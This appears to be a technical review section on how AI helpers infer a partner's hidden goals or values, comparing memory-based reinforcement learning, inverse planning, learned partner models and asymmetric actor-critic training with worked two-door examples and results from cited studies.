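The next action depends on sₜ. Training adjusts g along with the rest of the network, so the learner has to learn what to store. The running count is one possible g. A *transformer* instead keeps the past observations, up to a maximum context length, and learns how much each should influence its choice of action. The weights of all these networks stay fixed after training. If the helper still improves as it sees more of a partner, researchers call this *in-context* adaptation.

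The same idea developed in *meta-reinforcement learning*, or learning to learn, mostly on problems with no second agent. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained a recurrent network on randomly generated tasks. The network played several episodes of each task, received its past actions and rewards as inputs, and kept its hidden state until the task changed. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the weights change slowly across tasks while the hidden state adapts quickly to the current one. The network also learns to explore without an exploration bonus, because identifying the task early increases its total reward.

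Theorists describe the ideal version of this problem as a *Bayes-adaptive* decision process, in which the state includes the learner's belief about the task, so an action can be worth taking for what it reveals. The main difference between a trained helper and Duan and colleagues' agent is that the helper gets its evidence from watching a partner's behaviour and usually sees no rewards.

Recurrent networks had a poor reputation for some years because many papers that introduced specialised methods reported beating them. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, traced much of this to poorly built baselines. They gave the policy and the critic separate memories, and carefully chose the learning algorithm and context length. Adding inputs such as past rewards raised the return by up to 30%. Their version outperformed the specialised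 methods on 18 of 21 environments from six earlier papers. These were single-agent problems, so the results are only indirect evidence about cooperative agents. Still, when an agent with memory loses to a more elaborate method, the reason may be that its memory was poorly built.

### Whether trained networks behave this way

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, checked the argument on 14 problems simple enough to solve exactly. Ten were prediction tasks. In the other four, the agent repeatedly chose between two options with unknown payouts. The trained recurrent networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents.

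They also compared the networks' hidden states with the statistics an optimal agent would keep. They could generally translate the hidden states into those statistics, but translating back worked less well. They suspect the networks store more than necessary. For example, an optimal agent predicting coin tosses treats heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as the same, because only the counts matter. A network may store them differently.

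They also found that, on the tasks with two options, the hidden states of untrained networks often matched the optimal statistics about as well as those of trained ones. This is probably because a large random network maps each history to a different state, from which a researcher can recover almost anything about the history. Being able to read θ from a helper's hidden state therefore doesn't prove that the helper has learned to infer θ or that it uses it.

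Woodward and colleagues tested the idea on helping itself. Two agents had ten steps to collect objects on a small grid. Objects of one class were worth +1 and the others −1, and only the helped agent knew which class was which. In a second version, each of its moves also reduced the shared reward by 0.4. The average rewards were:

| Helper | Helped agent moves freely | Helped agent's moves are penalised |
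|---|---|---|
| Sees the goal | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Recurrent, goal hidden | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| No memory, goal hidden | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| No helper | 4.0 | 1.2 |

In the first version, the recurrent helper provided two thirds of the benefit of a helper that could see the goal, and in the second it provided six sevenths. Without memory, most of the benefit disappeared.

The helpers also learned to seek information. When Woodward and colleagues limited each agent's view to neighbouring cells, the helper followed its partner until a move revealed the goal, then collected objects alone. In another task, the helper knew the goal only half the time. When it didn't, it stepped into its partner's view, and the partner answered by moving closer to the object only if they should collect it. The agents received no reward for asking or answering. But they had trained together, so the partner was also learning to make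 itself understood.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) studies partners whose skills, rather than values, are hidden. It uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup for a shared reward. A recurrent agent trained with PPO decided which of two jobs its partner should do, and partners differed in how fast they were at each. A linear classifier could predict the partner's speeds from the agent's hidden state, with increasing accuracy as an episode went on. When the experimenters swapped the partner halfway through the episode for one with the opposite strengths, the agent changed the job assignments and soup production recovered.

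The phrase "only when it matters" in the title refers to a result from agents that could not assign jobs. Their hidden states held much less information about the partner, even less than those of an agent that had trained with a single partner. This fits the argument, since training on reward only leads a network to store information that will change its decisions. A designer therefore shouldn't expect a helper trained this way to have learned things about its partner that made no difference during training.

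### Adapting to unfamiliar partners

The most favourable recent evidence comes from *CooT* (Coordination Transformer), by Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026). They gave each artificial partner a hidden reward function built from events in Overcooked. One partner, for example, received a large penalty for picking up dishes. They also trained a *best response* for each partner, which is a policy for working with that particular partner. They then trained a transformer on 36 of these best responses to predict, from up to five past episodes with a partner, what the best response would do next.

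Wang and colleagues tested the transformer with 10 to 15 unseen partners in each of five kitchens, for 50 episodes per partner. It began with no history and improved over roughly the first 15 episodes. Its average return was 68.8, or 57% of the average for the partners' own best responses. A recurrent policy trained by reinforcement learning with a population of partners scored 56.2. PACE, a method for identifying which training partner the new one resembles, scored 36.0.

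The transformer did better mainly in kitchens that require close coordination. When several recipes were available, it scored 46.0 and the recurrent policy scored 29.4. In two other kitchens the recurrent policy scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the variation between training runs. When the experimenters switched partners without warning, the transformer took one to six episodes to recover. It performed worse when it remembered more than five episodes, which Wang and colleagues attribute to outdated evidence. In a study with 36 people, the transformer's average return was 63.5, compared with 53.0 for the next best agent, and half the participants chose it as their favourite partner.

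This is good evidence that a helper can adapt without an explicit model of its partner. It is weaker evidence for ordinary reinforcement learning, because the transformer learned by imitating policies that had each specialised in one partner. The recurrent policy is closer to the pure memory approach, and it did worse overall. A recurrent imitator that learned from best-response demonstrations, but whose memory covered only the current episode, scored 52.9, so the longer memory probably accounts for much of the gain. The score counts soup deliveries rather than the partner's hidden reward, so a helper does well if it works around a partner's dislike of dishes, whether or not this increases the partner's reward.

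In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) found almost no adaptation in *ad hoc teamwork*, which means working with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on anything beforehand. They used a harder version of Overcooked in which each agent sees only a 5 × 5 area, the recipe changes after each delivery, and wrong deliveries incur a penalty. The training data were about 150 million steps recorded while PPO agents learned to play with 80 partners that had also been trained by reinforcement learning. The test partners followed hand-written rules and ranged from those that contributed little on their own to those that could run the kitchen alone.

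They tried three main learners. *Algorithm distillation* trains a transformer to reproduce the actions of an agent as it improves, in the hope that the transformer will learn how to improve. A *decision-pretrained transformer*, the design on which Wang and colleagues built, predicts what a fully trained agent would do. The third learner, a version of a system called AMAGO, looks for the policy with the highest return using only the recorded data. The average returns were:

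| Learner | New partners, familiar kitchens | New partners, new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-pretrained transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO, recorded data only | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Returns stayed roughly flat over 100 episodes with the same partner. In one kitchen, with the least capable partners, algorithm distillation scored −18.0 and the decision-pretrained transformer −23.4, while random actions scored 0. Jing and colleagues tried longer contexts, larger networks, a recurrent network and the partner's actions as an extra input. Some helped a little, but none produced reliable adaptation.

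The averages are hard to interpret because the score often depended on the partner. With the most capable partners, both transformers scored 40 in four of the six familiar kitchens, and a helper acting at random scored between 35 and 40. With the two least capable kinds of partner, both transformers scored zero in those kitchens. The flat learning curves are stronger evidence of failure than the averages.

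A similar transformer adapted in Wang and colleagues' study but not in Jing and colleagues'. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues generated their training and test partners in the same way, while Jing and colleagues deliberately made theirs different. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Jing and colleagues tested unseen partners of the same kind as in training, scores were only moderately better and adaptation was still weak. The narrow field of view may also have contributed. All three learners trained on recordings of other agents, so the benchmark doesn't directly test the argument from average reward, which is about a policy that learns from the results of its own actions. The benchmark's partners also differ in how they play, not in what they want.

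### What the argument assumes

Mikulik and colleagues state two conditions for their result. The network must be able to represent the best policy, and training must converge to it. The second condition is often harder to meet. On a problem with 50 options and 500 choices, Duan and colleagues' network scored 438.9, against 463.7 for a near-optimal method designed by hand. The same network matched that method when they trained it to imitate it. The network therefore had enough memory, but reinforcement learning had failed to find the best way to use it.

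Helpers have had the same trouble. When Woodward and colleagues replaced simple inputs with images, about three quarters of the training runs for their pure memory design became unstable. In Minecraft, adding a recurrent network to PPO did not fix Laidlaw and colleagues' helper either. Learning from reward alone also doesn't use information that a simulator could provide, since a pure memory learner is never told the goal, even after the episode ends.

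Training also has to cover the values and behaviour that the helper will meet in use. Suppose a helper has learned the two-door game with an agent whose moves are right 80% of the time, and then meets one whose moves are right only 60%. It still waits for a lead of two, which now takes 3.8 looks on average and leads to the correct door only 69% of the time. Its average reward is zero, no better than guessing, whereas acting on the first move would have earned 0.1.

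The designer can address this problem by varying the reliability of the moves during training. The helper then has to remember how many moves were made in each direction, not just the difference, but the designer doesn't have to work that out or change the network. This is one of the best practical arguments for the approach. But it only works for the kinds of variation the designer thought to include. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that agents trained this way treat a new situation as if its uncertainty were already known, so they have no reason to be more careful with a partner unlike any they have met. Woodward and colleagues' helper raised human players' scores from 3.8 to 4.2, but it went after the wrong kind of object in 12% of games. In the other games it did as well with people as with its artificial partner.

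Finally, the reward in training has to depend on θ the way the helped agent's actual preferences do. The belief b(θ | h) affects the helper's actions only by weighting the returns for each value of θ. If the simulator rewards only finished houses, but the builder also wants to do some of the work personally, training gives the helper no incentive to notice that preference, however good its memory is.

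## The view that the helper should infer the other agent's goal explicitly

A helper that learns about θ only from its reward gets a signal that arrives late and mixes the effects of both agents' actions. Many researchers therefore divide the helper into two parts. One part watches the helped agent and estimates θ, and the other uses the estimate to choose the helper's actions.

The main argument for this division is that the estimator has much more data to learn from. Each episode gives only one return, but the estimator can check a prediction against every move the helped agent makes. In the two-door game, a designer who knows where the simulated agent is heading can count how many of 100 moves point to the correct door, and so estimate the true proportion, 0.8, to within about 0.04. Nobody has to open a door for this, so the estimator can keep learning even if the helper has settled on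 doing nothing.

An explicit estimate is also easier to inspect. When a household robot puts the plates on the wrong table, its designer can check whether the estimate or the plan was wrong. The designer can also replace the estimate with the true goal, which gives a baseline for the same helper when the goal is visible. A better estimator can be swapped in later without changing the planner.

### Inverse planning

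The classic estimator needs no training at all. It works out what an agent would do for each possible goal and compares this with what the agent actually does, which is why researchers call it *inverse planning*. The usual assumption is that the helped agent mostly picks good actions and makes expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the return from taking action a and then pursuing θ as well as possible, and the sum runs over all available actions. β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. With β = 0 the agent chooses actions at random, and with a very large β it almost never makes a mistake.

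Suppose the agent in the two-door game stands midway between the doors, five steps from each, and every step costs 1. It can step towards the red door or towards the blue one. If it wants red, stepping towards red leads to a total cost of 5, and stepping towards blue leads to a total cost of 7, because it has to walk back. The two values of Q are therefore −5 and −7. With β = 0.69, the probability that an agent who wants red steps towards red is

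e^(−3.45) / (e^(−3.45) + e^(−4.83)) ≈ 0.8

An agent who wants blue steps towards red with probability 0.2. If the helper starts with equal beliefs and sees this step, its belief that the agent wants red rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. This result depends heavily on β. With β = 0.2, the same step raises the belief only to 0.6, and with β = 2 it raises it to 0.98.

The 0.8 was given in the original game, but the formula also lets a helper that knows the floor plan interpret behaviour in a building where it has never seen the agent. With β = 0.69, an error that adds two steps is a quarter as likely as the best move, and one that adds six steps is 1/64 as likely.

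*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses this two-hypothesis update to predict what viewers will think an animated character wants, and then designs movements that make the character's goal clear. The prior need not be uniform. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) makes each goal's prior probability inversely proportional to the effort needed to reach it, such as the number of steps. If the red door were two steps away and the blue door six, the helper would start with a 0.75 probability that the goal is the red door.

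The formula treats every mistake as a slip in a single action, so it describes bad planning poorly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent in a maze that collects one key, heads for a gem, and then turns back because it needs a second key. An observer who expects random slips sees the return trip as a series of slips and remains wrong about which gem the agent wants.

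Their alternative assumes that the agent plans a few moves ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again. The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As new moves come in, it extends the plans and gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit. In a pilot study with eight people, this method's estimates of the agent's goal correlated at 0.89 with the participants' average judgements, compared with 0.51 for the method based on random slips. It also worked fairly well on human behaviour. Three quarters of the way through an episode, it ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the maze and 73% in a word puzzle with five possible goals.

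### Using one's own policy as the model

Inverse planning requires a planner, and a planner requires the rules of the environment. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by having the agent use its own policy to predict its partner. Their method, *Self Other-Modeling*, is an early example of explicit goal inference inside deep reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

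1. At the start of an episode, the agent gives each of its partner's possible goals the same score.
2. To choose an action, the agent gives its network the state of the game from its own position, its own goal, and the highest-scoring goal for its partner.
3. The partner makes a move.
4. The agent runs the same network again from the partner's position. This time the goal scores go in as the network's own goal, and the agent's goal goes in as the partner's. The output predicts what the partner would do if it had the same policy.
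5. The agent compares the prediction with the actual move and adjusts the goal scores by gradient descent to make that move more likely. The network's weights stay fixed. In most of the experiments, the agent made ten such adjustments per move.
6. The agent uses the new scores to choose its next action. Only at the end of the episode does the training algorithm update the weights, based on the reward.

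A goal is a discrete choice, so gradient descent can't adjust it directly. Raileanu and colleagues therefore use a smoothed random sample of the goal in step 5. The method resembles inverse planning with the policy network replacing the formula for P(a | s, θ). However, the agent acts on a single best guess of the goal and ignores how uncertain that guess is.

They compared it with a baseline that was given the partner's goal and with three other baselines, all with recurrent memory. Of these three, one had no model of the partner. The other two also learned to predict the partner's next action, one within the policy network and the other in a separate network that passed its hidden state to the policy.

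In the *coin game*, two agents collect coins of three colours on an 8 × 8 grid and have ten moves each. Each agent has a target colour that its partner cannot see. Both receive the same reward, which is found by squaring the number of coins they collect together in each colour, adding the squares for the two target colours and subtracting the square for the third. If they collect four orange coins, three cyan and one red, and their targets are orange and cyan, they earn 16 + 9 − 1 = 24. An agent that knows only that its own target is orange can't tell whether cyan coins are good and red ones bad, or the reverse.

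Self Other-Modeling earned more reward than all three baselines that weren't given their partner's goal. It collected more coins in its partner's colour than in the third colour, though fewer than in its own. The baseline that was given its partner's goal collected equal numbers of coins in its own and its partner's colours. The other three mainly collected their own colour, and took as many coins of the third colour as of their partner's.

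This happened even though the two action-predicting baselines were right about half the time, with five actions to choose from. Raileanu and colleagues see this as a weakness of implicit models. A probable reason is that an agent can often predict a move without knowing its purpose. If a cyan coin and a red coin both lie above the partner, "up" is a good prediction for either target, but the agent still doesn't know which coin to pick up. Predicting actions gives frequent feedback, but it is useful to a helper only if better predictions require knowing the goal.

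In the *recipe game*, two agents compete for ingredients on a small grid that has only enough for one of them to finish its recipe. Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of games against the baselines that couldn't see the other agent's goal, and lost 15–20%. It lost by a large margin to the baseline that could see the goal.

The *door game* is closest to the helping problem. Each agent has a goal behind one of five doors, and a door stays open only while an agent stands on its switch. Both agents earn 3 when either reaches its goal and lose 0.1 per step, and the game lasts at most 22 steps. One agent therefore has to give up its own goal, work out which door the other wants and stand on the right switch. Self Other-Modeling again did better on average than the baselines without access to the goal, but its lead over the action predictors was smaller. The agent using it could interpret a partner's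 behaviour only in a role that it had learned to play itself, and it needed more moves to identify the goal than in the other games.

Across the three games, the agent's guess about the other agent's goal became correct and stayed so until the end in roughly 60–80% of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, four fifths of these guesses came within the first five steps. Raising the number of adjustments per move from one to five increased the reward in the coin game by 6.9%, but going from 10 to 20 added less than 0.45%.

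Raileanu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the other player is just like the agent. This was roughly true in their games, because the agents had the same actions and learned in the same way. A robot that helps a person has much less reason to expect the person to act as it would.

### Learning to predict the partner

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption and learn the model from recordings of other agents. Their method, LIAM, has two networks. The *encoder* is recurrent and reads only what the helper itself has seen and done. It summarises this history as a list of numbers zₜ, called an *embedding*. The *decoder* uses zₜ to reconstruct what the partner sees and does at the same moment. Training reduces the error

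L = (1/H) Σₜ [ (ôₜ − oₜ)² − log p(aₜ | zₜ) ]

where H is the number of steps, oₜ is what the partner actually observed, ôₜ is the reconstruction, and p(aₜ | zₜ) is the probability that the decoder gave to the partner's actual action. After training, the designer discards the decoder, and the policy receives zₜ along with the helper's latest observation. The reward never adjusts the encoder, which learns only from the prediction error.

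One of LIAM's test environments hides the kind of information a helper lacks. Two agents and three coloured landmarks appear at random positions, and each agent has to go to the landmark of its own colour but can see only the other agent's colour. The agents can message each other, and the partner follows one of ten fixed policies. The learning agent has to find out its own colour by trying different messages and watching how the partner reacts. After ten steps, LIAM could identify the colour with more than 90% accuracy.

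The decoder learns to reconstruct the partner's observations, which include the agent's colour, so the colour acts as a label for the hidden variable θ during training. This makes the result less surprising, and it may explain why the method succeeds where pure action prediction failed in the coin game. When Papoudakis and colleagues removed either the partner's observations or its actions from the decoder's targets, returns in this environment fell significantly. An encoder that learned to predict only the agent's own observations and actions did worst.

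The upper reference for LIAM has an encoder that still receives the partner's observations and actions after training, which in this environment reveals the agent's colour. The lower reference is a recurrent policy without a separate model. LIAM's returns were closer to the upper reference than to the lower one in this environment and in two others, a foraging task with a partner and a game in which the agent had to escape from predators.

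Another baseline learned to identify which of the ten policies its partner was following. It did almost as well as LIAM in the message game, where the policies were clearly distinct, but worse in the other two games, where it couldn't tell them apart. A helper may not need to identify its partner if several possible partners would want the same help.

More recent systems use similar training signals. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) trains an agent's memory to predict its teammates' movements and rewards as well. This improved results and made training more stable in predator-prey games and simulated football. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) trains a separate memory to predict a partner's future actions and location, and gives more weight to moments when the partner is out of sight. Like LIAM,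 these methods need the partner's behaviour to affect what the helper observes. Otherwise, the embedding can only describe an average partner.

### Household assistance with several candidate goals

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft helper combines a goal predictor with a planner, and *NOPA* does the same for housework. In a simulated home, a main agent sets the table, loads the dishwasher, stocks the fridge, prepares a meal or fetches snacks. These tasks, with different objects, quantities and locations, give 661 possible goals. The helper has to speed up the job without knowing the goal or the type of task.

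A neural network proposes 20 goals based on how the home has changed since the start. It isn't given the order of events, because it was trained on episodes in which the main agent worked alone, and a helper would disrupt that order. For each goal, a planner predicts the main agent's next 15 steps. The helper discards a goal when the main agent does something that isn't in the plan for that goal. It draws 20 new goals when none are left or the 15 steps are over.

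The helper then looks for a subgoal, such as a plate on the kitchen table, that would be useful for many of the remaining goals. It scores each one by

p · max(L_M − L_H, 0) − L_H − (penalty for moving things unnecessarily)

where p is the share of candidate goals or predicted plans that include the subgoal, and L_M and L_H are the numbers of steps that the main agent and the helper would need to achieve it. Suppose that fetching some plates would take the main agent 40 steps and the helper ten. If 18 of the 20 candidates involve fetching them, the score is 0.9 × 30 − 10 = 17 before the penalty. If only six candidates involve putting them on the coffee table, and the distances are the same, that subgoal scores 0.3 × 30 − 10 = −1. The helper should therefore pick up the plates but not take them to the coffee table yet. In such cases, it often hands the objects to the main agent, which knows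 where they belong.

*NOPA* measures *speedup*, the number of steps the main agent needs alone divided by the number it needs with help, minus 1. A helper that knew the true goal achieved a speedup of 1.29, meaning the task took 44% as many steps as without help. The full system fell short of this but did better than every alternative without access to the goal. Performance dropped when the helper accepted the network's proposals without checking them against the main agent's behaviour, and when it drew its proposals at random. Planning for only the most likely goal did worse than considering several, particularly when the network had trained on 300 episodes instead of 6,000. In a trial with ten people, the methods ranked in the same order as with the simulated main agent.

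*NOPA* learns to propose goals from episodes in which the simulator knows the goal. Real households don't come with such labels. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, remove the need for them by training a language model to explain behaviour. The model reads what a person has done so far and proposes several goals mᵢ with probabilities qᵢ. Its reward in training is

R = Σ qᵢ [ log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ) ] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

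The first term is high when the proposed goals are plausible and make the person's actions likely. The second term is the *entropy*, which is highest when the model assigns every goal the same probability. The total of the two is highest when the model's probabilities match those given by Bayes' rule.

In the two-door game, the correct beliefs after one step towards red are 0.8 for red and 0.2 for the other door. Reporting them earns a reward of −0.69, while reporting either certainty in red or equal probabilities earns −0.92. Without the entropy term, certainty would still earn −0.92 but the correct beliefs would earn −1.19, so the model would learn to be overconfident.

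Training without goal labels still requires a way to calculate how likely the actions are given each goal. A planner does this in a grid world, and a much larger language model does it in the household tasks. The larger model also checks whether each goal is sensible, because otherwise the smaller model could score well by listing every object in the home. The training therefore relies on assumptions about behaviour built into the planner or the larger model instead of on goal labels.

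Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested the result in the household task from *NOPA* with the same planner, changing only the source of the goal estimates. Their main model was Qwen3-4B, a small language model with freely available weights. The speedups, here as percentages, were:

| Source of the goal estimates | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Random goals | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
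| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B after this training | 19.1% |
| Same, without the check that goals are sensible | 17.0% |
| Same, with only one hypothesis | 10.3% |
| Same, without the entropy term | 5.2% |

The trained model's lead over Gemini-3-Flash is small given that there were only 16 test episodes. In a study with 12 people, Gemini-3-Flash did slightly better, at 23.4% against 19.7%, though the difference was not statistically significant. The more important comparison is with the same small model before training, which achieved only 2.6% with people. The experiments don't include a helper that knows the true goal, so it's unclear how much of the possible benefit the trained model provides. The figure of 1.29 can't be used to estimate this, because the newer experiments used a different set of episodes and hid part of the home.

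In the grid world, where a person tries to bring two coloured blocks together, the trained models achieved speedups of 23.0% and 24.5%. The untrained models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, achieved none, because their guesses kept changing and the helper kept turning around. Part of the gap may be because only the trained models' instructions included the hint that the person would pick up the nearest block first.

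### Inferring a reward function from examples

A person's values may also be a mixture of competing preferences, such as safety and speed. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, infer such a mixture by comparing behaviour with a library of examples. They called this "active goal deduction" in a 2024 preprint, *Collaborative AI Teaming in Unknown Environments via Active Goal Deduction*.

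The library contains the observations, actions and reward functions of simulated agents. To estimate how likely an action is under a reward function R, the method searches for similar actions in similar situations and gives more weight to examples whose reward functions are close to R. In the two-door game, it would search the simulated agents whose goal was the red door and find that 80% of their moves were towards it. It can then update its belief by Bayes' rule without planning for each R.

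The helpers also train in advance on many randomly drawn reward functions, with R as an input to the policy. When they meet an unfamiliar agent, they replace R with an estimate and need no further training. The "absence of reward" in the title applies only to work with the new agent, since the earlier training uses rewards that depend on R.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue that the helper should act on an unbiased estimate of the reward function rather than the most probable one. Suppose the helper has a belief of 0.6 that its partner cares only about safety and 0.4 that it cares only about attacking. The most probable reward function gives attacking no weight, but the average gives it a weight of 0.4. They prove that learning from unbiased estimates leads to an optimal policy. The proof relies on the estimates converging to the truth as the library and the observations grow.

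With few observations, a helper that acts on its average estimate of the reward can stop looking too soon. After one move towards red in the two-door game, opening the red door is worth 0.6 on average. A policy that takes this average as the true reward will open the door immediately, because another look subtracts 0.1 and can't change a reward it treats as fixed. The best rule is to look again, but the helper can find it only by planning with its uncertainty as well as its average estimate.

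The main tests used battles from the video game StarCraft, with hidden rewards that combined keeping friendly units alive and damaging the enemy. On one map, the method worked with 11 types of unfamiliar agent and earned an average reward of 2.31. A policy with a fixed, aggressive style earned 2.07, and the best policy trained on the same range of rewards without inferring which one applied earned 1.80. On the hardest maps, the method improved rewards by up to 50%. In a separate predator-prey game, it adapted within five to ten epochs when its partners' goals changed.

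The method also has a normalised score of 98.9 out of 100 on the StarCraft map, where 100 is the score of whichever tested method did best with each type of partner. The table of results has no goal-visible baseline, so we can't tell from this score how close the method came to a helper with access to the true reward.

### Computation and early mistakes

One objection to explicit inference is that it requires a lot of computation. The baseline used by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues computes a complete policy for every goal before it starts. In the maze with keys and gems, this took 3,326 seconds for only three goals and still didn't converge. Their own method took 3.3 seconds to start. In a cybersecurity problem with 20 goals, the baseline took 18,038 seconds and their method took 375. However, the baseline needed less computation for each later step, and it also started faster in a taxi problem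 with only 125 states. Three quarters of the way through a taxi episode, the baseline identified the goal in 92% of cases, compared with 67% for their method.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) reports that even when planning is done as the episode unfolds, exact inference takes computation proportional to the number of goals, the amount of planning per step and the number of steps. Checking every possible house in Minecraft is therefore infeasible. The helper can instead use visible clues to propose a few goals and check only those. In a game where an agent builds words from lettered blocks, for example, it might propose "pink" after seeing "i" on top of "n". *NOPA*'s proposal network does the same for household goals.

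Another option is to shift computation to training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared their trained model with AutoToM, a system that performs inverse planning with a language model for each question. Both used versions of the same small model. On questions about a person's goals in the grid world, the trained model was right 95.0% of the time, compared with 49.3% for AutoToM, and used 3.6 trillion operations per question, compared with 344 trillion. However, training required four high-end graphics processors, and another four for the household tasks. Self Other-Modeling also took longer to train than its baselines, because it adjusts its estimate of the goal after every move.

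A more serious objection is that wrong guesses early on can use up much of a short episode. In one of Papoudakis and colleagues' examples, the agent had inferred by step 7 that its colour was blue and headed for the blue landmark. It corrected its guess to red only after step 10. In the door game, a similar mistake would have taken up a good part of the 22 steps.

A helper with only memory starts with the same shortage of evidence and can make the same mistake. An explicit estimate adds the risk of treating the best guess as a fact. In the household tests, the trained language model lost almost half of its speedup when it could report only one hypothesis. An estimator is therefore much more useful to a helper if it also reports how uncertain it is.

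The helper can also try to get the evidence sooner. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a robot steers a person towards situations where the person's next move depends on their goal. If a corridor leads to both doors, for instance, it helps to get the person quickly to the point where the corridor divides. The robot weighs this information against progress on the task. It inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than the baselines in both a collaborative and a competitive setting.

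It is often simpler to ask the other agent what its goal is. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks a question when it expects to learn enough to justify the interruption. In the two-door game, a truthful answer at the start would be worth up to 0.412, the difference between knowing the goal and playing the best waiting strategy. Once the helper has seen a lead of two moves, the answer is worth only 0.118.

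Even a correct estimate can come too late to change what the helper is doing. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) calls this the "belief-action gap". It measures how often an agent that has correctly judged its teammate's skill still picks or continues an action that is out of date, duplicates the teammate's work or doesn't fit with it. The agents in these experiments plan with a language model. One proposed remedy is to let the updated belief interrupt the action in progress, instead of only adding the belief to the text the model reads before its next plan.

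## The view that values should be shown in training and hidden only in use

A simulator draws θ at the start of every episode and uses it to compute the reward. A helper trained on reward alone uses little of this information. Goal inference uses more of it by treating θ as a label, but the finished helper then depends on an estimate of the goal. On another view, the designer should give θ to the critic, which predicts future reward and is needed only during training. The helper then never has to receive θ or estimate it explicitly.

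### A critic that knows the goal

Researchers call this design an *asymmetric actor-critic*, because the policy (the "actor") and the critic have different inputs. The policy π(a | h) receives only the history h. The critic receives both h and θ, and estimates Q(h, θ, a), the expected return if the helper takes action a and then follows its current policy. After each batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the critic's predictions to fit the rewards. It then makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic predicted, and less likely if it led to a lower one.

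It might seem that this critic would teach the helper to act as if it knew the goal. The two-door game shows why it doesn't. After one move towards red, a helper that otherwise waits for a lead of two has these expected returns:

| Action | Goal is red (probability 0.8) | Goal is blue (probability 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the red door | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Look again | 0.818 | 0.171 | 0.688 |

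The critic rates opening the door 0.182 higher than looking again when the goal is red, and 1.171 lower when the goal is blue. The policy receives the same history in both cases, so it can't respond differently. What it learns therefore depends on the average, which is 0.088 higher for looking again.

The general argument has two steps. The helper chooses its action from the history alone, so once we know h, the action tells us nothing more about θ. Averaging the critic's values over the belief therefore gives the ordinary value of the action:

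Σ b(θ | h) · Q(h, θ, a) = Q(h, a)

The other factor in the policy gradient, ∇ log π(a | h), doesn't contain θ, so it is the same for every θ in that average:

E[ ∇ log π(a | h) · Q(h, θ, a) ] = E[ ∇ log π(a | h) · Q(h, a) ]

With an accurate critic, the average update is therefore the same as it would be without θ; that is, the gradient is *unbiased*. Baisero and Amato proved this in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* for a critic that receives the history and the full hidden state. In an assistance game, the history usually includes the state of the world, so θ is the only part of the hidden state left to give the critic.

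Baisero and Amato suggest that θ helps by making the critic easier to train, even if it doesn't change the average update. Without θ, the critic first has to learn what a long history implies about the situation. Knowing θ gives it a strong hint. By their argument, a θ drawn at random from the correct belief would in theory work as well as the true one, but a designer rarely knows the correct belief, whereas the simulator already has the true θ.

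### Why the critic also needs the history

Some asymmetric methods give the critic the hidden state but not the history. This can bias the updates. A common way to score an action is

reward + value of the next situation − value of the present situation

where the critic supplies both values. In the two-door game, a critic that receives only θ has a single value for each goal. If the helper waits for a lead of two, that value settles at 0.588, the average return of a whole episode. Looking doesn't change θ, so every look scores −0.1 + 0.588 − 0.588 = −0.1. After one move towards red, opening the red door scores 0.6 − 0.588 = 0.012 on average. Training would therefore push the helper to open the door too early, because the critic can't register that a look has improved the helper's knowledge.

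Baisero and Amato showed that the problem is general. A policy with memory can act differently in the same state depending on what it has observed, so the state alone doesn't determine the expected return. They compared critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 training runs per setting. In two of the tasks, the agent must choose at a fork between an exit to heaven and an exit to hell, and can learn which is which by first visiting a priest. A critic with only the state gave the fork the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest. Only the critic with both the state and the history led to a policy that solved these tasks. The state-only critic was competitive in just one of the eight. Privileged information isn't always an advantage, since in three other tasks a critic with only the history did as well as the one with both.

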